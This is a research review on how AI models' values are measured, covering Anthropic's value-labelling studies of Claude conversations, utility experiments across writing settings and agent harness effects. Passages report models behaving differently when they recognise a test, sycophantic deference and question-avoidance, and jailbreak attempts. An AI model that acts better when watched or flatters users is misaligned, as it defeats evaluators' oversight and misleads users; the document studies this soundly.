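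Sycophancy can also hide a preference. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants judged the models' advice more reassuring than human advice and more aligned with their initial opinions. A model like this might recommend its own favourite when a test prompt contains no opinion, but defer to a user who expresses one. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes a less visible form of sycophancy, in which models prefer to avoid questions when an honest answer would be unwelcome. Researchers who looked only for flattery in the replies would miss it, and those who asked models to choose between questions could mistake it for a dislike of the subject.

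Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Questionnaires are easy to recognise, so a model that gives more respectable answers in tests could seem better in a questionnaire than it is in ordinary use. When Betley and colleagues added a note telling models that the giraffe prompt was an evaluation, the bias fell on average. Few of the closed-weight models seemed to suspect a test without being told. Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning, which reveals more than the summaries the researchers used for most of these models, showed signs of suspicion in only about 5% of replies. If some models recognised the test without mentioning it in their reasoning, the bias could be larger in ordinary use than measured.

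A model's motives could also go undetected if it recognises that it is being tested. A model that treated Zhou and Ackerman's sponsor as fictional would have no reason to write a better essay to bring about the promised outcome, however much it preferred that outcome. Slama and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their models may have recognised the prompts as research, and that the effect on their results is unclear.

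The best protection against distortion from a model recognising a test is to change only one detail between prompts, such as the name of a company. Both prompts then look about equally like a test, so recognising a test is unlikely to create a difference between the responses, though it could shrink or hide a difference that exists in ordinary use. The bias that Betley and colleagues found is therefore easier to interpret than the lack of an effect in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment.

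## Value lists drawn from what models write

Schwartz's list of ten values does not include accuracy, so researchers who use it to sort a model's replies cannot record that a reply was accurate. Any list borrowed from human psychology has this limit, because researchers can find only the values already on it. The alternative is to name the values expressed in what models write and build the list from those names. Researchers at Anthropic have done this on the largest scale, in two studies that each cover about 300,000 real conversations with Claude.

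### Two methods from 2024

Many personality questionnaires are based on the words people use to describe one another, on the theory that people coin words for the differences that matter to them. In 2024, Biedma, Yi and colleagues applied this idea to models in a framework called ValueLex. They asked more than 30 models for words describing what they valued, then grouped the words by meaning and by how they occurred together. This gave three main groups: competence, character and integrity. The models were still describing themselves, so the result was a new list of stated values.

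Generative Psychometrics for Values, which Ye and colleagues published the same year, works on ordinary text. One model splits a text into short statements that each express a view. A second model identifies which values each statement relates to and whether it supports or opposes them. Suppose an AI system answers the business plan with "I love your ambition, but you've left out the rent, and that could sink you." The first model might turn this into "ambition is admirable" and "overlooking a cost is dangerous", and the second might count these as support for achievement and security, respectively. Averaging over many statements gives a score for each value. The method needs no questionnaire, but researchers must still supply the list of values to score.

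### From 700,000 conversations to 3,307 values

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) built their list from Claude's everyday conversations. (A different team produced VALACT-15K.) They define a value as a normative consideration that "guides how a model reasons about or settles upon a response", though they could observe only the response. A response can express a value without naming it. If a user complains about being in the wrong role at work and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the response expresses "personal agency". If Claude suggests using the mismatch to build new skills, the response expresses "professional growth".

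The study began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from Claude.ai's free and Pro plans during one week of February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the model in 91% of them. Many conversations leave little room for values, so a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated how much subjective judgement each one called for.

| Level | Example from the prompt | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purely objective | "What's the capital of France?" | No |
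| 2. Mostly objective | "Debug this function" | No |
| 3. Mostly subjective | "Plan a 2-week Italy itinerary" | Yes |
| 4. Purely subjective | "Should I become a vegetarian?" | Yes |

This left 308,210 conversations, or 44% of the sample. Human reviewers checked 90 of the model's decisions to keep or discard other conversations and agreed with 97.8% of them. A bigger concern is that even a perfect filter would probably discard cases in which a value influences a factual reply. Betley and colleagues' question about giraffe spots, for instance, would probably have been discarded because it has a right answer.

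Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each remaining conversation and listed the values in Claude's messages. Its instructions were to look for places where Claude endorsed the user's values or helped the user achieve them, introduced considerations of its own, or redirected a request. The model gave each value a label of one to four words, and could answer "none". Separate prompts covered the values users stated outright, how Claude responded to the users' values, and the task.

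Huang and colleagues illustrate this method by running the same prompts on public conversations from WildChat. In one, a user pressed a chatbot to prove that currency trading violates Islamic law. The chatbot described both sides of the debate and recommended asking a scholar, and its reply was labelled "epistemic humility", "religious respect", "neutrality" and "deference to expertise". In another, a chatbot shortened product titles for plastic chillies and a fake pudding, and the labels were "helpfulness", "efficiency", "clarity" and "practical competence". Even a simple reply apparently counts as expressing values by this measure. Claude's side of the conversation received four labels per conversation on average, and only 1.4% of conversations received none.

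The team dropped labels that appeared in only one or a few conversations, which left 3,307. (Zhang and colleagues later built their dilemmas from these.) The team then converted each label into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for labels with similar meanings. They used the k-means algorithm to group labels with similar embeddings, and a language model named each group. Repeating this process produced 266 groups, then 26, then five.

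| Domain | Share of all value labels | What the values concern |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Getting things done well and efficiently |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Acquiring, organising and checking knowledge |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community and respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, ethical treatment and preventing harm |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, self-expression and wellbeing |

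The researchers told the algorithm to produce five top-level groups and then edited the names by hand, so the number of domains is their choice. The share of labels in each domain is more informative. More than half are practical or epistemic, and few of the human value lists that Huang and colleagues examined include anything like "logical coherence". The new list has some equivalent for all of Schwartz's values and adds a separate entry for accuracy, a value that appears in 5.3% of conversations.

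Five labels account for nearly a quarter of the total: "helpfulness" (in 23.4% of conversations), "professionalism" (22.9%), "transparency" (17.4%), "clarity" (16.6%) and "thoroughness" (14.3%). Three-quarters of the values each appear in less than 0.04% of conversations, or fewer than about 125. Some of this rarity comes from the labeller using different words for similar values. For example, "technical excellence", "technical competence" and "technical precision" are counted separately and would rank higher if combined.

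The rarest labels included "dominance" and "amorality", values that Anthropic had not intended its model to express. Huang and colleagues passed the few conversations with such labels to the company's safety teams as possible jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety training.

### How Claude's values follow the task and the user

To find out which values go with which tasks, Huang and colleagues compared how often a value and a task occurred together with how often they would if they were unrelated. They used the adjusted residual,

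r = (O − E)/√(E(1 − p)(1 − q)),

where O is the observed number of joint occurrences, E is the expected number, and p and q are the value's and the task's shares of the total. Take an invented set of 10,000 labels, of which 200 are "healthy boundaries" and 500 come from relationship advice. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide about 200 × 500/10,000 = 10 times. If they actually coincide 40 times, r is 30/√(10 × 0.98 × 0.95), or about 9.8. With 3,307 values to test, some would look significant by luck, so the researchers counted only residuals above 4.33, well above the usual threshold of 1.96.

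Claude expressed "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" unusually often in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial historical events, and "human agency" in conversations about the ethics and governance of technology. Some of these links are almost automatic, since it would be hard to discuss a disputed event well without caring about accuracy. The relationship advice is more revealing, because Claude could have stressed loyalty or forgiveness instead.

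Huang and colleagues also use the residuals to compare links, describing the one between "historical accuracy" and controversial events (24.6) as stronger than the one between "creative collaboration" and writing science fiction (20.7). A high residual is good evidence that a link exists, but it is a poor measure of the link's strength because residuals also grow with the amount of data. With ten times as many labels in the same proportions, the residual in the invented example would rise from 9.8 to 31, although the link would be no stronger.

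Some values depended less on the task. Huang and colleagues divided the standard deviation of each value's frequency across tasks by its average frequency, and got the lowest results for "transparency" (1.23), "helpfulness" (1.30) and "thoroughness" (1.42). They suggest that such values may guide Claude across situations in the way Schwartz thinks human values guide people. But even for these values, the standard deviation was larger than the average. And "helpfulness" may be stable mainly because it describes nearly any competent reply.

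The values Claude expressed also varied with the user's. When users expressed "professionalism", Claude did too 69.1% of the time, about three times its rate across all conversations. When users valued "deception", mostly while trying to get around Claude's safeguards, Claude tended to express "honesty", "harm prevention" and "ethical integrity". Overall, Claude expressed the same value as the user in 20.1% of the conversations where it supported the user's values and in 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted them.

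Huang and colleagues leave open whether this mirroring is sycophancy. Part of it comes from the method, because the labelling prompt counts helping users achieve their values as expressing those values. If a user asks for a clear cover letter and the model writes one, that counts as mirroring "clarity", though it isn't flattery.

### What strong resistance consists of

For each conversation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also chose one of seven descriptions of how Claude had responded to the user's values. How often it chose each description depended heavily on the task.

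| Response to the user's values | All subjective conversations | Creative writing | Software development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 40.2% | 12.5% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 13.3% | 7.4% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 9.8% | 5.0% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 7.6% | 3.1% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 9.4% | 0.7% |
| No user values to respond to | 35.7% | 12.1% | 70.3% |

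Reframing means accepting a user's concern while offering another way to look at it. It was most typical of conversations about mental health and relationships, where users expressed values such as self-improvement or physical attractiveness and Claude responded with "emotional validation".

Strong resistance (3.0%) occurred mostly when users wanted harmful or explicit content or help with hacking. The labeller had instructions to choose this description whenever Claude refused a request at any point, so the figure is partly a refusal rate. It doesn't measure how often Claude argues against views it could reasonably dispute. The high share of strong support has a similar problem, since Huang and colleagues found that the labeller chose it too readily when users asked for persuasive text. Writing a good social media post for a cause means making the user's case as forcefully as possible, which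 the labeller could take for strong support.

A separate prompt collected only the values that Claude stated outright. Claude stated values more often when resisting or reframing, and these values were more often ethical or epistemic, such as "intellectual honesty" and "harm prevention". Huang and colleagues suggest that resistance may reveal Claude's core priorities. A simpler explanation is that refusals usually include a reason, while help doesn't need one.

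The researchers also compared models, and the results depended on the task. Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users in 9.5% of conversations, against 2.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But people used the two models for different tasks, and a much larger share of Opus's conversations involved creative and academic writing. Within creative writing, Opus strongly resisted less often than 3.7 Sonnet (7.9% against 10.5%), so the totals alone don't show that Opus was stricter in general.

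### Compressing the list into four axes

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, from July 2026, adds these controls and shortens the list. The researchers merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339 and sampled 309,815 conversations involving subjective tasks. They sampled equally across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language. The conversations took place over two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's news article *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, which also examines the method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in every conversation.

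A fixed list makes conversations easier to compare, because the labeller can no longer give one value several names. But like a borrowed list, it can miss values that a model expresses. The values came from Claude 3 and 3.5 models in early 2025, so the list would have no label for a value that only newer models express.

The next step was dimensionality reduction, which replaces many columns of data with a few that preserve as much of the variation as possible. The table below illustrates this with invented data for five values and six conversations, where 1 means the value is present and 0 means it is absent.

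| Conversation | Warmth | Encouragement | Accuracy | Rigour | Brevity | Axis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Warmth and encouragement tend to appear together, as do accuracy and rigour, but values from one pair never appear with values from the other. A single score, ½ × (warmth + encouragement − accuracy − rigour), can therefore replace the four columns. Weights of ±½ keep the score on a scale comparable with a single column because their squares add up to 1.

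The variances of the five columns add up to 1.17 and the variance of the score is 0.75, so the axis captures 64% of the variation. It doesn't capture brevity, since A and B get the same score although only A is brief. A second axis could recover that difference. With real data, software chooses the weights that preserve the most variation, then computes further axes from the variation that remains.

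Anthropic wanted the axes to describe Claude's replies, not users' requests. If Hindi speakers asked for comfort more often than Russian speakers, for example, Claude would look warmer in Hindi even if it treated identical requests identically. The researchers therefore controlled statistically for each conversation's task, topic and user values, and they kept four axes.

| Axis | Values that contribute most at the first end | Values that contribute most at the second end |
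|---|---|---|
| Deference–caution | Accommodation, adaptability, respect for preferences | Responsible communication, responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth–rigour | Positive framing, warmth, encouragement | Rigour, accuracy, transparency |
| Depth–brevity | Nuance, critical thinking, user empowerment | Brevity, compliance, accommodation |
| Candour–execution | Honesty, intellectual humility, transparency | Results orientation, optimisation, action orientation |

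The names of the axes are interpretations, and some values count towards more than one axis. Accommodation counts towards both deference and brevity, and transparency towards both rigour and candour. The two ends of an axis aren't necessarily opposites. The Decoder reports that more warmth tended to come with less rigour, and more deference with less caution, but that depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candour and execution. A middle score is therefore ambiguous. A reply that warmly praises the business plan and carefully works out the missing cost could get the same score as one that does neither.

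Together, the four axes capture 15% of the variation that remains after controlling for task, topic and user values. If the 339 values varied equally and were uncorrelated, four axes would capture only about 1%, so the labels do contain real patterns. The axes summarise some broad tendencies, but they don't capture the other 85% of the variation, so they would be a poor basis for predicting which values Claude will express in a given reply.

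### Differences between models

Anthropic averaged the positions of each model's conversations on each axis. The table gives the averages on three axes, in standard deviations from the mean of the whole sample.

| Model | Deference–caution | Warmth–rigour | Depth–brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.14 towards deference | 0.17 towards warmth | 0.14 towards brevity |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.09 towards deference | 0.10 towards rigour | 0.08 towards brevity |
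| Opus 4.7 | 0.24 towards caution | About 0.07 towards rigour (implied) | 0.23 towards depth |

The implied figure follows from the other two models' averages, because three samples of equal size must average out to zero. It doesn't fit Anthropic's description of Opus 4.7 as the model that leans most towards rigour, since by these numbers Opus 4.6 leans further that way.

No model is more than about a quarter of a standard deviation from the mean. The widest gap between two models is 0.38 standard deviations, between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on the deference–caution axis. If positions on the axis follow bell curves of about the same width, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for two identical models. With around 100,000 conversations per model, a gap of that size is not plausibly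 due to chance, but a user could infer very little from one conversation about which model they were talking to.

People might still notice differences between the models over many conversations. The labelling tool wrote a short description of how Claude expressed each value, and Anthropic grouped these descriptions to find each model's distinctive habits. Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to affirm users' ideas, joke and offer comfort. Opus 4.7 more often challenged false assumptions, criticised users' work and warned of risks unprompted. Opus 4.6 got straight to the point and stayed within the request.

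Anthropic points out that these profiles match what its staff and users already thought of the models, and takes this as a sign that the method measures something real. The match is evidence of convergent validity, though not strong evidence. The Decoder objects that it isn't an independent check, because the results largely match Anthropic's own earlier descriptions of the models. A better test would be to have people place replies on the axes without knowing which model wrote them.

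### Differences between languages

Languages differed most on the warmth–rigour and candour–execution axes. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it more often used polite language and humour and affirmed people's ideas. It leaned most towards rigour in English and Russian, where it was more likely to challenge assumptions, correct details and ask for evidence. Claude was also most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. It leaned towards candour in Dutch, for example by admitting its own errors, and towards execution in Indonesian.

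In Anthropic's example of why this matters, a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker show Claude the same business plan, and one might end up thinking better of it than the other. The study's Hindi and Russian conversations came from different people with different plans, so it didn't test this directly. Statistical controls can only partly make up for these differences, because two requests with the same task, topic and stated values can still differ in tone.

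Researchers at the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab studied a separate set of Claude conversations. According to Anthropic's summary of their early results, Claude was warmer in conversations where people were more positive. If people write more cheerfully in some languages than in others, part of Claude's extra warmth in those languages could be a response to their tone. Claude's warm replies may also cheer people up.

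Anthropic doesn't know what causes the language differences. Claude has much more training data in some languages than in others, so training it to express consistent values may work less well where data is scarce. The kinds of text also differ, and a language whose training data is mostly professional writing might bring out different values. Or Claude may be following the conversational norms of each language, which many users would want. Claude's constitution doesn't specify how values should vary between languages, so Anthropic has no written standard for deciding which differences to correct.

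### Claude as its own labeller

In both studies, Claude models labelled the values Claude had expressed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to see helpfulness, since its training emphasises it. They add that Claude may be better at recognising the principles behind Claude's replies. A second labeller from another company would help to show whether either is true.

A constant bias would do little harm to the July study's comparisons. If Sonnet 4.6 overrated warmth in every conversation, every model's score would rise and the gaps between them would remain. A bias that affected only some conversations would do more harm. Sonnet 4.6 labelled its own conversations as well as those of the two Opus models, and it might label its own style more favourably than theirs.

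Language raises the same problem, since Sonnet 4.6 may read an ordinary courtesy in Hindi as warmth when a Hindi speaker would barely notice it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out remaining language bias. Translation is a sensible but imperfect test. If the content stays the same, any change in the labels should come from the labeller, but translation can change the content too. Hindi has several words for "you" with different levels of formality, so a translator has to add a degree of politeness that the English original may not have had.

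Human reviewers accepted the 2025 labels for Claude's values in 79 of the 80 conversations they checked (98.8%). These were conversations that users had submitted as feedback, not a sample from the study. The reviewers were supposed to come up with values themselves, then judge whether the model's list covered them and its reasoning made sense. This test is easier to pass than a comparison with labels that people had written without seeing the model's answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't measure how often two reviewers agreed.

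Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives broader warnings about the tool behind both studies, now called Anthropic Insights. It advises outside researchers to read the tool's groups as interpretations. If a question requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will give one even without evidence. For example, if asked about users' attitudes to running, it might conclude that someone who wanted book recommendations prefers to sit still. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. The accuracy figures in the tool's original paper measure how well it identified the topics of conversations, so they don't apply to judgements about how a model behaved.

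These warnings apply more to *Values in the Wild*, which used open-ended labels, than to the July study. The appendix recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and the July study used them for its axes. It used grouped descriptions only to illustrate the differences between models. *Values in the Wild* did allow the answer "none", but the labeller gave it for only 1.4% of conversations, so the option may not have done much to prevent forced judgements.

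### What outsiders can check

No one read the conversations for these studies, and people outside Anthropic have no access to them. The tool reports only totals and descriptions of groups, and it drops any group drawn from too few conversations or accounts. This protects users, but it also prevents anyone from checking a surprising label against the original conversation.

In spring 2026, three outside groups designed their own studies for the tool. Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied how people collaborate with Claude, the Oxford lab studied how they feel while using it, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time it saves programmers. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review the results for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse Claude, but had no other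 control over the findings. Outsiders can therefore now study this kind of data, although none of the three groups repeated the measurement of values.

They also found that badly worded questions are hard to catch. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat because its conversations are public. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories on the Claude data. Anthropic discarded all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the prompt was badly worded.

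Huang and colleagues published their prompts and the frequency of every value, so anyone can apply the prompts to public conversations with other companies' models. Researchers can also put their own questions to Claude directly. Pourdavood (2026) did this with items from the World Values Survey in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* and found that cultural context changed how Claude framed its answers but not the positions it took. Both approaches avoid depending on Anthropic for the data, but they can't confirm the figures from Claude's private traffic.

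### Labels record expression, not motive

If a user asks Claude to write a prayer, the prayer will express religious devotion. Huang and colleagues' definition puts this value on Claude's list because it guides what Claude writes. They admit it is unclear whether Claude "holds" the value in any sense. They found this harder to decide for real-world material such as marketing than for fiction, where readers expect authors to write things they don't believe. Some of the variation in values between tasks must therefore come from what people ask Claude to write, and is little evidence of what Claude would favour if it could choose.

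The labels can also miss a value that affects a reply without showing in it. A labeller reading Claude's reasoning about the giraffe bet could easily mark "honesty" as present, since Claude often insisted that it was ignoring the bet. Researchers had to compare many replies to expose the bias, and no one can do that with a single past conversation.

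## How the task and setting change measured values

The values Claude expresses vary between tasks partly because people ask for different things. To isolate the effect of the task itself, researchers have to present the same choice in different tasks. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (June 2026) does this with about 1.2 million choices made by five models.

### The same choice in five settings

Each prompt required a model to choose one of two options, without refusing or declaring a tie. The "neutral" version contained only the question. The other four versions also had the model write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. A line before the options named the task, and a line after them instructed the model to carry it out. The model could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning in that setting, then had to name its choice on the last line.

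The researchers varied the task but did not assign the models characters, because a model told to play someone else should express different values. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4, Qwen3 30B and two sizes of Llama 3.

One experiment used 50 outcomes, most based on those in *Utility Engineering*. They included averting a death in South Asia, owing someone $100, saving 100 bees and stopping an attempt to shut the model down. Every model compared every pair 20 times in each setting, and the researchers fitted a separate set of utilities for each setting. In the other experiment, models compared countries.

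### A stable order with unstable details

The overall order of the 50 outcomes changed little between settings. The rank correlation between a model's rankings in two settings averaged 0.96, and nuclear war and mass extinction ranked near the bottom in every setting. Yet on average 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings.

These figures are compatible because a correlation across such a varied list leaves room for a lot of local movement. For 50 outcomes, the rank correlation is

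ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(50 × 2,499),

where d is the number of places an outcome moves. If ρ is 0.96, the squared moves add up to about 833, which is what we would get if every outcome moved about four places. The actual average was 2.5 places. The 60.8% figure also gives each outcome ten chances to change, one for each pair of settings. Within a single pair of settings, 21.9% of ranks differed significantly.

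Ranks changed most often among the animals (34% of comparisons) and human lives (24%), and least often among world events (7%). The researchers suggest that models are less stable on questions with little objective basis. Ranks could also change often simply because outcomes have similar utilities. The human-life outcomes consist of one death averted, or one healthy year of life added, in each of seven world regions. A model that valued people everywhere almost equally would give these outcomes similar utilities, so small shifts could often change their ranks.

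Crowding is a less plausible explanation when very different outcomes swap ranks. In school essays, Claude ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in vlog scripts and for none in the other three settings. The rankings changed most in Reddit posts, where Claude ranked debts and a crash in American house prices higher than in the other settings.

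### How much the exchange rates shift

The most striking figure in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* is that exchange rates between outcomes shift by a factor of 2.47 at the median. To get it, the researchers divided one outcome's utility by another's in each setting, ignoring minus signs. They then divided the largest of the five results by the smallest. (These rates are simpler than the ones in *Utility Engineering*, which came from curves fitted to different quantities of each good. A ratio of 2 here doesn't establish that a model would trade two of one thing for one of the other.)

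Comparing only the largest and smallest values makes the shift look bigger than it usually is. Suppose the rate between two outcomes is 10, 12, 15, 18 and 24.7 in the five settings. The largest is 2.47 times the smallest, but the average difference between two settings is a factor of about 1.56. In the real data, the average is 1.55. Testing more settings can raise the largest-to-smallest ratio but never lower it. Random error also raises it. If the true rate never changed but each measurement had a random error of about 10%, the largest of five would still typically be about 26% above the smallest.

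The ratio of two utilities is also unstable when the denominator is close to zero. The researchers set the utility of "no change" to zero in every setting, so an outcome that hardly matters, such as receiving $1, probably has a utility close to zero. If outcome A stays at 2 while outcome B rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the ratio falls from 20 to about 7, although neither utility has moved far. Dividing by such small utilities probably explains the most extreme results, such as the 5% of outcome pairs for which Mistral's ratio shifted by a factor of at least 155.

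A large sum of money should be a safer denominator, and the researchers repeated the calculation with two.

| Outcomes compared | Largest rate divided by smallest | Average difference between two settings |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of outcomes | 2.47 | 1.55 |
| Each outcome with receiving $1 million | 1.92 | 1.37 |
| Each outcome with receiving $100 million | 2.09 | 1.42 |

Near-zero utilities account for some of the headline figure, and the choice of the largest and smallest settings accounts for more. A typical change of setting moves a rate by roughly 40% to 55%, which is still too much to justify quoting a single exact rate for a model.

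Even this may be too high, because the zero point can move. Suppose A has a utility of 2 and B has a utility of 1. If a model comes to dislike "no change" more, both utilities might rise by 1, to 3 and 2. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.5, although the model would choose between A and B exactly as before. Something like this may have happened with Mistral, which strongly disfavoured "no change" in Reddit posts.

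Writing before choosing also increased the shifts. When Qwen had to answer immediately, its median largest-to-smallest ratio fell from 2.33 to 1.36.

### Why a bare question is also a setting

The experiment on countries retests a well-known audit, *The silicon gaze* by Kerche, Zook and Graham, which asked GPT-4o mini 20.3 million questions in spring 2025, such as whether Germany or Brazil is safer. The questions compared 197 countries, as well as states, cities and neighbourhoods, on 311 topics, from better bread to smarter people. The model had to reply with one name, and it was asked about each pair twice, with the names in opposite orders. A place gained a point if the model picked it both times and lost a point if the model rejected it both times.

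The model put every high-income country in the top group for having smarter people and most African countries in the lowest. Kerche and colleagues conclude that such bias is intrinsic to generative AI. The University of Oxford's announcement, *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026), describes the result as being about "ChatGPT’s answers". But ChatGPT doesn't usually answer this way. When the researchers asked the ChatGPT website for the best country in the world, it gave a long reply with several criteria, though the countries it listed were all rich and mostly Western. The researchers acknowledge that forcing a choice suppresses such nuance. GPT-4o mini gave the same answer 97% of the time when they repeated a question, but this shows good reliability only within that setting.

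The retest used 15 countries and six questions, four of them subjective, such as which country has better vibes, and two factual, on democracy and life expectancy. To measure bias, the researchers subtracted the average rank of the seven countries in the Global North from the average rank of the eight in the Global South. The gap is 7.5 if every northern country ranks above every southern one, and zero if the two groups have the same average rank.

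For the larger Llama model, the gap on the subjective questions was 2.7 with the bare question, 2.6 in news articles, 2.2 in Reddit posts and school essays, and 0.7 in vlog scripts. Compared with their averages, all five models leaned further north with the bare question and further south in vlogs. An audit that uses only bare questions will therefore tend to overstate how much these models favour the north in other kinds of writing.

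Models still adopt a style when the prompt doesn't specify a task. When given only a question, they wrote formally, used nearly the same vocabulary as in news articles, and hedged more than in any other setting. They seem to have treated the question as a request for a short, careful essay.

The retest didn't include GPT-4o mini or any other OpenAI model, so it does not refute the original audit. Claude, Mistral and Qwen favoured the Global South on the subjective questions, but that could be due to the questions as much as the models. For example, a model might rate a southern country's culture as more interesting and still call its people less smart.

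To check that the setting mattered more than incidental details, the researchers repeated the country experiment on the larger Llama model with different wording and at different temperatures. Changing the temperature made a significant difference in 5% of comparisons, which is what chance alone would produce. Rewording did so in 10%, and changing the setting in 37%. But the rewording was mild, such as replacing "writing" a news article with "producing" one. The researchers also did not run this check for exchange rates, so it is unclear how much rewording alone would change them.

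### When averages hide a reversal

Averaging a model's scores over settings can hide differences that matter when choosing between models. Suppose model A scores 70 for candour when it gives feedback and 40 when it writes advertisements, while model B scores 50 and 60. Both average 55, so the averages wouldn't show that A is the better choice for candid feedback and B for candid advertisements.

Statisticians separate such effects by dividing the variation in scores among them. In this example, the model alone explains none of the variation, because the two models' averages are equal. Feedback averages 60 and advertisements average 50, so the task alone moves each score 5 points from the overall average. Each score then differs from its task's average by another 10 points. Squaring these differences and adding them gives 4 × 5² = 100 for the task and 4 × 10² = 400 for the rest, so 80% of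 the variation depends on the combination of model and task. This part, called the interaction, can reverse a ranking.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* reports a similar breakdown for ordinary writing. Nine models wrote about 100 topics in the five formats, and software scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. On average, the model explained 40% of the variation in scores, the format 40%, and the interaction between them 20%. The models' ranking changed with the format, but most scores differed from a reference text by well under one percentage point, so models can swap ranks even when their writing barely differs.

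Psychologists measure the stability of values in two ways. Rank-order stability is whether people keep the same order relative to each other on one value, so that Jack always cares more about tradition than Jane does. Ipsative stability is whether one person ranks their own values in the same order, so that Jack always cares more about tradition than about benevolence. Models A and B in the example would fail a test of rank-order stability.

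*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) applied both measures to 21 models, all now old. Each model chatted with a copy of itself about grammar, jokes, poetry, history or chess, then answered the 40-item PVQ. In some runs, it also played one of 60 characters from Tolkien's books or one of 50 real people. The researchers wanted the answers to change with the assigned character but not with the topic of conversation.

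When it wasn't playing a character, the most stable model kept its values in much the same order whatever the topic, with a correlation of 0.84. But when models played characters, a few messages about chess changed the differences between those characters more than eight years of early adulthood changed the differences between people. The highest rank-order stability was 0.43 when models played Tolkien's characters and 0.50 when they played real people, compared with 0.66 in a study that followed people from age 20 to 28.

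Rank-order stability was lower in longer conversations. For the most stable model, it fell from 0.42 after three messages to 0.15 after 43, while ipsative stability hardly changed. The characters were drifting towards the same set of values, which ipsative stability alone would not have shown because each character still looked consistent on its own.

### Agents and the software around them

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by searching files or editing records. A harness is the software that connects the model to these tools and gives it instructions for how to proceed. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the harness changes the values an agent expresses.

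The researchers built 4,335 tasks in simulated workplaces and services, each with an unstated conflict between two values. In an invented example, an agent updating staff records might have to choose between helping a manager quickly and protecting an employee's privacy. Psychologists checked the tasks and the scoring guides. A judge model scored what the agent paid attention to, how it interpreted the evidence and what it did. Each value received an adherence score, apparently out of 10, and the researchers also ranked the values by which one the agents favored when two conflicted.

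They ran three of their 14 models in four harnesses. For a given model and value, the highest and lowest scores across harnesses differed by more than 1 point in 74% of cases and by more than 2 points in 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked conformity seventh among Schwartz's ten values in a basic harness and second in the open-source harness OpenClaw. Moving from the basic harness to Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29 but raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.18 to 7.67. This reversed the two models' order, as with models A and B, and no single correction for Codex could remove the reversal.

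Dong and colleagues argue that changing the harness matters about as much as changing the model, but their comparison is uneven. They compare differences between harnesses on individual values with differences between models' averages over many values, and averaging hides much of the variation between models. On respect for authority alone, models in the basic harness scored from 2.09 to 7.80. A harness could also change an agent's score without changing the agent's priorities. For instance, if the harness makes the agent read more files, the agent may notice more of what the judge is looking for.

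They also tried to make the three models rank five moral values in a new order. With an instruction in the prompt, an average of 1.3 of the five values were in the intended position, compared with one expected from a random order. With instructions packaged as a "skill", which the harness loads, the average was 3.7. That comparison favours skills, because it uses each model's best result from three harnesses, while the prompt was tried in only one. Still, GPT-5.4 with a skill in Codex reproduced the entire order. Whoever configures an agent can evidently make large changes to the values it expresses. Dong and colleagues did not investigate what caused the shifts.

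### Three explanations for a shift

A setting might change what the model treats as important. Models learn from newspapers, Reddit posts and school essays, which are written by people with different values, and naming one of these formats may bring out the values of the people who write in it. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* leans towards this explanation, noting that the effects appear in models from different companies and countries, which suggests that they come from pretraining.

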